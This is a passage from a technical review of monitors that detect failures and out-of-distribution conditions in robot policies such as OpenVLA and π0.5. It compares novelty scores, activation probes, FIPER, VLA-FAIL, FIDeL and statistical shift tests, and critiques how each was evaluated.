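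The three observation scores barely beat the rule on average, so a monitor that detected only the changes could have done almost as well. This doesn't prove that the scores were detecting the changes, and the familiar successes that PCA-kmeans flagged suggest otherwise. ACE beat the rule by a wider margin, mostly on Stacking and PushT.

The real-robot results are better evidence that novelty scores can reveal failure. Every test rollout took place in changed conditions, so the rule scores only 0.5. Balanced accuracy on Pretzel and PushChair was 0.65 and 0.92 for logpZO, 0.72 and 0.80 for RND-OE, and 0.82 and 0.80 for ACE. The novelty scores must therefore have responded to more than the presence of a change. They may still have responded to its size, since larger changes are likely to cause more failures. The figures are also rough because each task had only 20 rollouts, and one more false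 alarm on Pretzel would lower balanced accuracy by 0.05.

Römer and colleagues report average scores for each of the four groups, but they pool all of a task's rollouts when they report detection and false alarm rates. A false alarm rate for novel successes alone would show more directly whether harmless novelty triggers the alarms.

### Changing only the image

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* controls the starting conditions more tightly. The study ran OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, on five simulated tasks from the LIBERO-10 group. Each task used the same 20 stored starting states under every condition, and only the image sent to the policy changed. The four conditions left the image unchanged, covered part of it with a black rectangle, shifted it sideways or vertically, or rescaled its colours.

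Because the starting object layouts matched, they can't explain the difference in success rates between conditions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the number of successes from 57 in 100 rollouts to 17 in 100. The data therefore include both successes and failures with and without the rectangle, which a fair test needs. A detector that flagged every rollout with the rectangle would catch 83 of the 126 failures and flag 17 of the 74 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71.

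The main result comes from a supervised probe rather than a comparison of those groups. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one of OpenVLA's internal layers, trained to recognise steps shortly before a logged failure. Automatic rules, with no manual check, set the time of failure at the first sign of a wrong object, a drop or a stall, or at the time limit if none of these occurred.

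With the rectangle in place, the probe at the best of three layers separated the last 15 steps before the logged failure from other steps in failed rollouts with an AUROC of 0.972. Because all of these steps come from failed rollouts, the figure doesn't measure whether the probe can tell a failing rollout from a successful one.

Comparing steps within failed rollouts prevents the probe from scoring well just by detecting the rectangle, since a rectangle appears at every step. But the probe could still score well by tracking elapsed time. If every failure ran to the time limit, a step counter would reach an AUROC of 1 without any information about what went wrong. The study acknowledges that the probe may respond to task progress.

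The probe's area under the precision-recall curve was less impressive, at 0.352. Averaged over thresholds, only about a third of the steps it flagged fell in the window before failure. A probe can have a high AUROC and still flag many steps wrongly, because failures take up only a small part of each rollout. The probe still did far better than a baseline that measures how much OpenVLA's actions change when the image is slightly disturbed. The baseline's AUROC was 0.496, about the same as chance.

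A more serious problem is that the study fitted and tested the probe on separate runs with the same tasks, starts and random seed. The seed also determined how the images changed, so a test rollout could nearly repeat one used to fit the probe, and a high score might reflect that similarity. The study therefore claims only that the activations separate the two kinds of step in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new rollouts.

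When the probe was applied to the shifted images without refitting, its AUROC fell to 0.689. This is above chance, so the probe had learned more than what steps with a black rectangle look like. But the shifted runs also reused the tasks, starts and seed, so even this test wasn't independent.

### Three warnings per rollout

The probe also produced 3.32 separate warnings per rollout on unaltered images. This rate may include correct warnings as well as false alarms, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 ordinary rollouts on unaltered images. During each warning, the system also replaced the policy's action with a dummy action, which could have changed what happened next.

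The number of warnings depends largely on how the study set the threshold. It used the 95th percentile of per-step scores from the same rollouts in which it counted warnings, and any score, however good, exceeds that threshold on about 5% of those steps. Each warning lasted three steps, and warnings covered 2.63% of all steps, so given the number of warnings per rollout, the average rollout must have had about 380 steps. About 19 of those would be above the threshold. The count fell to about three because each warning required two high steps in a row and was followed by a five-step pause.

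A threshold based on the highest score in each successful rollout would have raised fewer alarms, because it limits alarms per rollout rather than per step, but it might also have missed more failures. The 3.32 warnings therefore show that a probe with a high AUROC can still interrupt a robot repeatedly, but not how the probe would perform with a better threshold.

With the black rectangle, the count rose to 10.02 warnings per rollout. The probe may have responded to the additional failures or to the rectangle itself. Comparing warning counts between the 17 successes and the 83 failures under the rectangle would help separate these explanations.

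The condition with rescaled colours can't test the probe, because OpenVLA reportedly never failed in it. That result is hard to believe, especially with matched starts, because rescaling the colours would have had to turn all 43 failures into successes without causing any new ones. The study doesn't explain this. Until someone repeats the experiment, the other success rates deserve some caution too, because they came from the same system.

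The study proposes a stricter protocol for future tests. Researchers would use different starts for fitting and testing, use several random seeds, and test new seeds, tasks and kinds of change separately. They would choose the layers and the warning window in advance, check the failure times by hand, and calibrate the threshold on separate rollouts. To estimate uncertainty, they would resample whole rollouts, since neighbouring steps are too similar to count as independent evidence.

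## Combining novelty with evidence about the task

If a harmless change and a failure produce the same embeddings, no density score can separate them, so a monitor needs other evidence. This could come from the policy's planned actions, a model with information about the task, the results of earlier rollouts in the same conditions, or labelled failures. Most of this evidence helps a monitor avoid false alarms when novelty is harmless, but less of it helps detect failures that look familiar.

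### Requiring novelty and uncertainty together

Römer and colleagues combine their novelty score, RND-OE, with their measure of action uncertainty, ACE, in a monitor called FIPER. It raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds at the same planning step. They argue that neither score is enough alone, because a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene, and it may also be briefly uncertain about its actions in a rollout that goes on to succeed, for example because the demonstrations varied.

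They compared this rule with one that raises an alarm on either sign. The table gives averages over their five tasks.

| Threshold | Both signs: failures caught | Both signs: false alarms | Either sign: failures caught | Either sign: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Step-by-step | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |

With the step-by-step threshold, raising an alarm on either sign is little better than flagging every rollout. On failed rollouts, this rule raised the alarm after 2% of the time limit on average, compared with 30% when the rule required both signs. Römer and colleagues still consider the either-sign rule useful where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive, and they advise pairing it with the flat threshold.

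The two rules also have different guarantees. If each sign alone has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ on familiar successes, then

$$P(\text{both}) \le \alpha, \qquad P(\text{either}) \le 2\alpha.$$

An operator who wants a 5% bound with the either-sign rule can calibrate each sign at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successful rollouts instead of 19. The bounds apply only to the flat and band thresholds, and only in familiar conditions.

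If a new tablecloth keeps the novelty score above its threshold from start to finish, FIPER's alarm depends only on action uncertainty. Its false alarm rate is then the same as the uncertainty score would have by itself, and any tolerance for the cloth comes from that score. Requiring novelty matters only when the scene looks familiar, where it suppresses alarms about uncertain actions.

We can see how much the novelty requirement contributes by comparing FIPER's balanced accuracy with that of ACE alone.

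| | Sorting | Stacking | PushT | Pretzel | PushChair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE alone | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| FIPER | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On the three simulated tasks, the requirement changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. The average over all five tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.78, mostly because of PushChair, which had only 13 successes and 7 failures. If both monitors caught the same share of failures on PushChair, the gain there is about four fewer false alarms. The novelty score must have stayed below its threshold at some moments when the policy was uncertain but went on to succeed, even though the chair started in an altered pose in every test.

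### Familiar failures that a two-sign rule can miss

FIPER can't raise an alarm while the observations look familiar, however uncertain the policy is. It also can't raise one while the policy's actions are certain, however strange the scene looks. Several of the failures that begin in familiar conditions therefore escape it:

- A robot that hovers in an ordinary pose shows no novelty.
- A robot that confidently fetches soup instead of butter may show neither novelty nor uncertainty.
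- A waxed block makes the scene unusual once it slips, but if the policy carries on as though it still held the block, its actions may stay certain.
- An unlucky action sample gives no novelty until its effects are visible, and by then the policy may be certain again.

Compounding error suits the rule better, because the robot drifts away from the demonstrations and may become less certain as it does.

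The number of familiar failures the rule misses in practice depends on the task. On PushT, 90 of about 196 failures began in familiar conditions, and FIPER's results imply that the rule caught about 98% of all failures. Even if every failure it missed was a familiar one, it would still have caught more than 90% of the familiar failures. But it also raised an alarm on 56% of successes.

Rollout length may account for part of this result. One of FIPER's two windows spans 50 planning steps, longer than any PushT rollout, so the score is effectively a running total from the start of the rollout. Römer and colleagues had found that such totals detect failed rollouts mainly by their length. The step-by-step threshold reduces the problem because it compares each total with the totals of successful rollouts at the same step. That comparison becomes less useful once most successful rollouts have ended.

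### Accepting either sign

Seligmann and colleagues' monitor, VLA-FAIL, instead raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or a measure of inconsistent planning crosses its threshold.

The second measure, action chunk consistency (ACC), uses the overlap between chunks. On most tasks, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ planned 20 actions, carried out 10 and then planned 20 more, so each of the next 10 moments had an old planned position and a new one. For one direction of movement, with $n$ overlapping moments, the score is

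$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\text{old}_i-\text{new}_i|}{\text{range of the new positions}},$$

and the monitor averages it over the three directions. If the gripper is about to travel 30 mm, a gap of 3 mm between the plans scores 0.1. If it is about to travel only 3 mm, the same gap scores 1, because a mismatch matters more during slow, precise work. A minimum value for the range keeps the score from exploding when the robot stands still.

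Policies sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so the monitor smooths the score. At each planning step, it adds 90% of the previous smoothed value to 10% of the new score. A single change of plan therefore has little effect, but a lasting disagreement takes about seven planning steps to move the smoothed score halfway to its new level. Seligmann and colleagues show real rollouts in which this delay made ACC's alarm late, while the Mahalanobis distance could give an earlier one.

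ACC needs only the chunks that the policy already generates, whereas STAC samples many at each step. The whole monitor added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step.

The table compares the two signs on some of the real-robot tasks. The smaller VLA, X-VLA, has 0.9 billion parameters. The last column in each group shows the share of rollouts that both signs flagged, calculated by adding the two separate shares and subtracting the share that at least one sign flagged.

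| Task and policy | Failures caught: distance | ACC | Either | Both, at most | False alarms: distance | ACC | Either | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3% | 82% | 82% | 3% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% | 40% | 96% | 40% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 61% | 50% | 69% | 42% | 12% | 25% | 33% | 4% |
| Stack T, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 53% | 35% | 66% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
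| Mixer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 24% | 17% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rule that required both signs would have missed most failures on all of these tasks. It might have caught fewer than the table suggests, because the two signs could have appeared at different times in the same rollout.

These figures help explain why FIPER and VLA-FAIL use opposite rules. At their own best settings, FIPER's separate scores each caught about nine in ten failures but also flagged around half of successes, so the main problem was false alarms. VLA-FAIL's separate scores, which use flat thresholds with a 5% target, often miss most failures and mainly need better detection. The best rule depends on how sensitive the individual scores are, so changing the thresholds could reverse the choice.

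The either-sign rule can catch an erratic failure in a familiar scene, which FIPER can't do until the scene becomes unusual. But VLA-FAIL still raises an alarm if a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, pushes the Mahalanobis distance over its threshold, no matter how consistent the plans are.

The low false alarm rates in the table don't show otherwise. Seligmann and colleagues drew their 20 calibration successes at random from the test rollouts, which mixed familiar and changed conditions, so the thresholds may already allow for some of the changes. One unusual success can also raise a threshold enough that the score misses most failures, which may be why the distance caught only 3% of failures on Blocks. Some of the tests were also small. Stack T had about 12 successes left after calibration, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 22%, at 95%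 confidence.

In the tests, the distance tended to detect more failures than ACC on tasks where the policy kept retrying an action or fell back on default movements that didn't suit the scene. This is some evidence that loops can be detected from a policy's features, at least when the conditions have changed. ACC did better where the robot moved in rapid jerks.

Adding the distance doesn't always help. In the LIBERO-Plus simulations, ACC alone had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve than the combination (0.96 versus 0.94 for X-VLA, and 0.75 versus 0.72 for $\pi_{0.5}$). The combination gave earlier alarms for X-VLA but not for $\pi_{0.5}$.

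Neither sign detects failures in which the features are ordinary and the plans are consistent. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. VLA-FAIL missed more of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on Mixer, the task that depends on following instructions, than on any other task. ACE caught 77% of them with false alarms on about 1% of successes, so the policy's uncertainty provided evidence of failure that its consistency did not. To detect semantic failures, Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model.

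### Asking what an anomaly means

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents a system called FIDeL. It first checks the camera image for anything unusual, then uses a vision-language model to assess whether the anomaly threatens the task.

1. A pretrained vision network computes features for each small patch of the demonstration images. For every patch and every moment of the task, FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation across demonstrations.
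2. For a new image, FIDeL finds the cheapest overall matching between its patches and those of each stored moment, a calculation known as optimal transport. The cost of matching two patches is the distance between their features, measured in standard deviations. The lowest total cost is the anomaly score, and the moment that achieves it shows which stage of the task the image resembles.
3. A conformal band gives each patch its own threshold at each moment. FIDeL flags the image if more than a chosen share of patches exceed theirs.
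4. The vision-language model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, receives a description of the task, the best-matching demonstration image, the current image and a heat map of the suspicious patches. It then labels the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

To test FIDeL, the team recorded BotFails, a dataset in which a person steers a robot arm through ten household and industrial tasks, such as making coffee, sorting groceries and measuring voltage. It includes harmless anomalies, such as someone walking past in the background, and failures, such as a spilled cup. The team also tested FIDeL on a soldering task performed by a learned policy, where stray screws in the workspace were harmless and dropping the soldering iron was a failure.

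Rolland and colleagues first measured how well the scores detect anomalies of any kind. FIDeL's score had an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails, compared with 0.652 for logpZO, and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.826. An alarm about a passer-by counts as correct in these figures, so they measure novelty detection rather than failure detection.

The team then relabelled the harmless anomalies as normal. On soldering, the share of normal images that FIDeL's score and thresholds alone correctly left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. Adding the vision-language model recovered much of the loss. The complete system caught 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of non-failure images unflagged. On BotFails, it was 17.4 points more accurate than existing systems.

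These rates are per image, not per rollout. A 25.2% false alarm rate could mean that a few successful rollouts triggered alarms throughout or that nearly every one triggered an alarm at some point. In the second case, an operator who stops the robot at the first alarm would interrupt nearly every successful rollout.

The second stage can only remove alarms, not add them. Suppose the anomaly detector flags 95% of failures and 60% of harmless changes, and the vision-language model confirms 90% of the flagged failures and 20% of the flagged harmless changes. The system then catches $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$ of failures and raises alarms on $0.60 \times 0.20 = 12\%$ of harmless changes. The second stage greatly reduces false alarms in novel scenes, but the system still misses failures that don't look unusual, because they never reach the vision-language model. In one soldering rollout shown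 in the paper, the model also filtered out a few real failures.

FIDeL misses some failures because of how it matches images. It compares the current image with every stored moment, so a normal action in a normal place can find a match even if it comes too early or too late. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that must press buttons in a set order, where each press may look fine even though the sequence is wrong. The method also allows patches to match at different positions in the image, which can make it less sensitive to small misplacements.

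A more basic limitation is that the vision-language model is given information about the task but not about the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, altered lighting makes OpenVLA fail in most rollouts and $\pi_0$ in only a few. The model would probably judge a new lamp harmless, as a person would, and it would give the same verdict for both policies if the image and task description were the same. It could still recognise the failed grasp that follows, but the alarm would then detect the failure rather than predict it. BotFails can't show how often harmless-looking changes make a policy fail, because a person controlled the robot and a new lamp doesn't usually confuse a person.

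### Measuring performance in the new conditions

The easiest way to learn whether a policy can cope with a change is to watch it try. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) build a test on this idea in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They count new conditions as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. The cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With that cost, the shifts that should not cause an alarm under their definition are the benign shifts with a tolerance of zero. For example, flying in a repainted room should not trigger an alarm if colour doesn't affect the drone's policy.

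The test needs a guaranteed limit on the policy's cost in familiar conditions. Farid and colleagues get one from the way they train the policy. Before using any data, they choose a prior distribution $P_0$ over the weights of the network. Training on $m$ environments turns it into a new distribution $P$, from which they draw one policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected cost in the training distribution satisfies

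$$C_{\mathcal D}(\pi) \le C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\|P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

Here $C_S(\pi)$ is the average cost over the training environments, and $D_2$, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. The goal of training is to make the entire right-hand side small, which favours policies that perform well while keeping the distribution close to the prior.

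Because of the square-root term, the limit is close to the observed training cost only when there are many training environments. With $\delta$ set to 5%, even if $D_2$ were zero, the limit would be 8.7 percentage points above the training cost with 1,000 environments and 26.5 points above it with 100. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations would have to become much worse before its cost exceeded such a limit.

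After some episodes in new conditions, the test calculates how likely such a high average cost would be if the new conditions were no worse than training. If that probability is below a level chosen beforehand, the test reports a harmful shift. To illustrate with a binomial calculation, suppose the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is 20%.

| Failures in five new rollouts | Chance of at least this many if the failure rate is 20% |
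|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% |

At a significance level of 1%, four failures would trigger an alarm and three would not. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1% plus $\delta$, because the guaranteed limit could be wrong. Farid and colleagues report that their method needed only a few trials in experiments with grasping robots and drones flying through wind and obstacles.

They also run the test in reverse, to look for evidence that the new conditions are no worse than training. If the evidence meets neither test's threshold, the answer is "unknown". This third answer is useful because a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that the robot is safe.

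A graded cost can give more information than success and failure alone. For example, the cost could depend on how close a drone came to an obstacle. Near misses would then raise the average cost, and the test might detect a harmful shift before the first crash.

The approach resembles Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, but the guaranteed limit comes from training rather than from a separate set of familiar rollouts. Engineers therefore have to train the policy this way and can't add the guarantee to an existing VLA afterwards.

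Of the four combinations of novelty and outcome, this test handles novel successes best, because continued success in a new scene gives no reason for an alarm. But like Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it needs completed episodes, so it can't stop an episode in progress. It also doesn't respond to ordinary failures in familiar conditions. For example, if a policy normally fails in 10% of rollouts, the guarantee allows it to keep failing at that rate.

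A novelty score and a cost test could complement each other. The score can trigger supervision when a robot first enters an unfamiliar scene, before any outcomes exist. After enough supervised rollouts, the test could show whether novelty alarms in that scene still need a response. The result would apply only to the average over those rollouts, so the test could still miss a single cup position where the policy performs poorly.

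### Learning from outcomes and progress

A monitor that must judge the current rollout can instead learn from past failures. Suppose a classifier trains on embeddings from successes and failures, with failures making up a share $\rho$ of the data. Ideally, its output is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid x)=\frac{\rho\,p_F(x)}{\rho\,p_F(x)+(1-\rho)\,p_S(x)},$$

which rises with the ratio $p_F(x)/p_S(x)$, so it ranks embeddings in the best possible order. In the four-region example with the new tablecloth, such a classifier would still catch the failures in region D that the updated density score misses. The probe in SAFECAST is a classifier of this kind.

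This advantage depends on the training data. The classifier cannot learn that region D has become ordinary unless the data include successes with the new cloth, and it may miss a type of failure that the data don't include.

Zhu and colleagues' VLA-Scope first classifies a start as familiar or OOD, then uses outcomes in its second stage. After 60 actions, its failure predictor reaches an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC drops to 0.791 without the policy's internal representations from the execution, so these representations add evidence that the rest of the input lacks.

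A plain novelty flag can't explain the result, because all the reported outcomes come from altered scenes. The predictor could still gain something by recognising the type of change, since camera changes caused far more failures than layout changes. Across the 1,400 rollouts, a rule that ranked camera changes as riskiest, layout changes as safest and the other five types in between would have an AUROC of about 0.62. A rule that also took the task into account would do better, but the gap between 0.62 and the predictor's AUROC suggests that the predictor uses more than the type of change.

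A prediction made after 60 actions can't use evidence from later in the rollout, such as the stall that began at about action 68 in the rollout with a new background. Repeating the prediction during the rollout could catch such a stall, but only after it began.

Progress monitors such as Bhardwaj and colleagues' *Progress Probes P²* deal with stalls more directly. A robot that hovers in a familiar pose falls behind schedule even though its embedding looks normal, while one that works steadily on an unfamiliar tablecloth stays on schedule. Progress evidence could help identify both failures in familiar conditions and successes in novel ones.

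An estimate of task progress can also miss in-distribution failures and mistake benign shifts for failures. A robot that spills coffee beans may not slow down, and one that fetches the wrong item may seem to make good progress unless the estimate takes the instruction into account. In a new scene, a harmless change that slows the robot could put it behind schedule even if it would still finish in time.

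Zhang and colleagues' *EQC* takes its signal from the policy's action generation, so it doesn't need to measure whether the scene looks familiar. However, its AUROC pools conditions with very different success rates.
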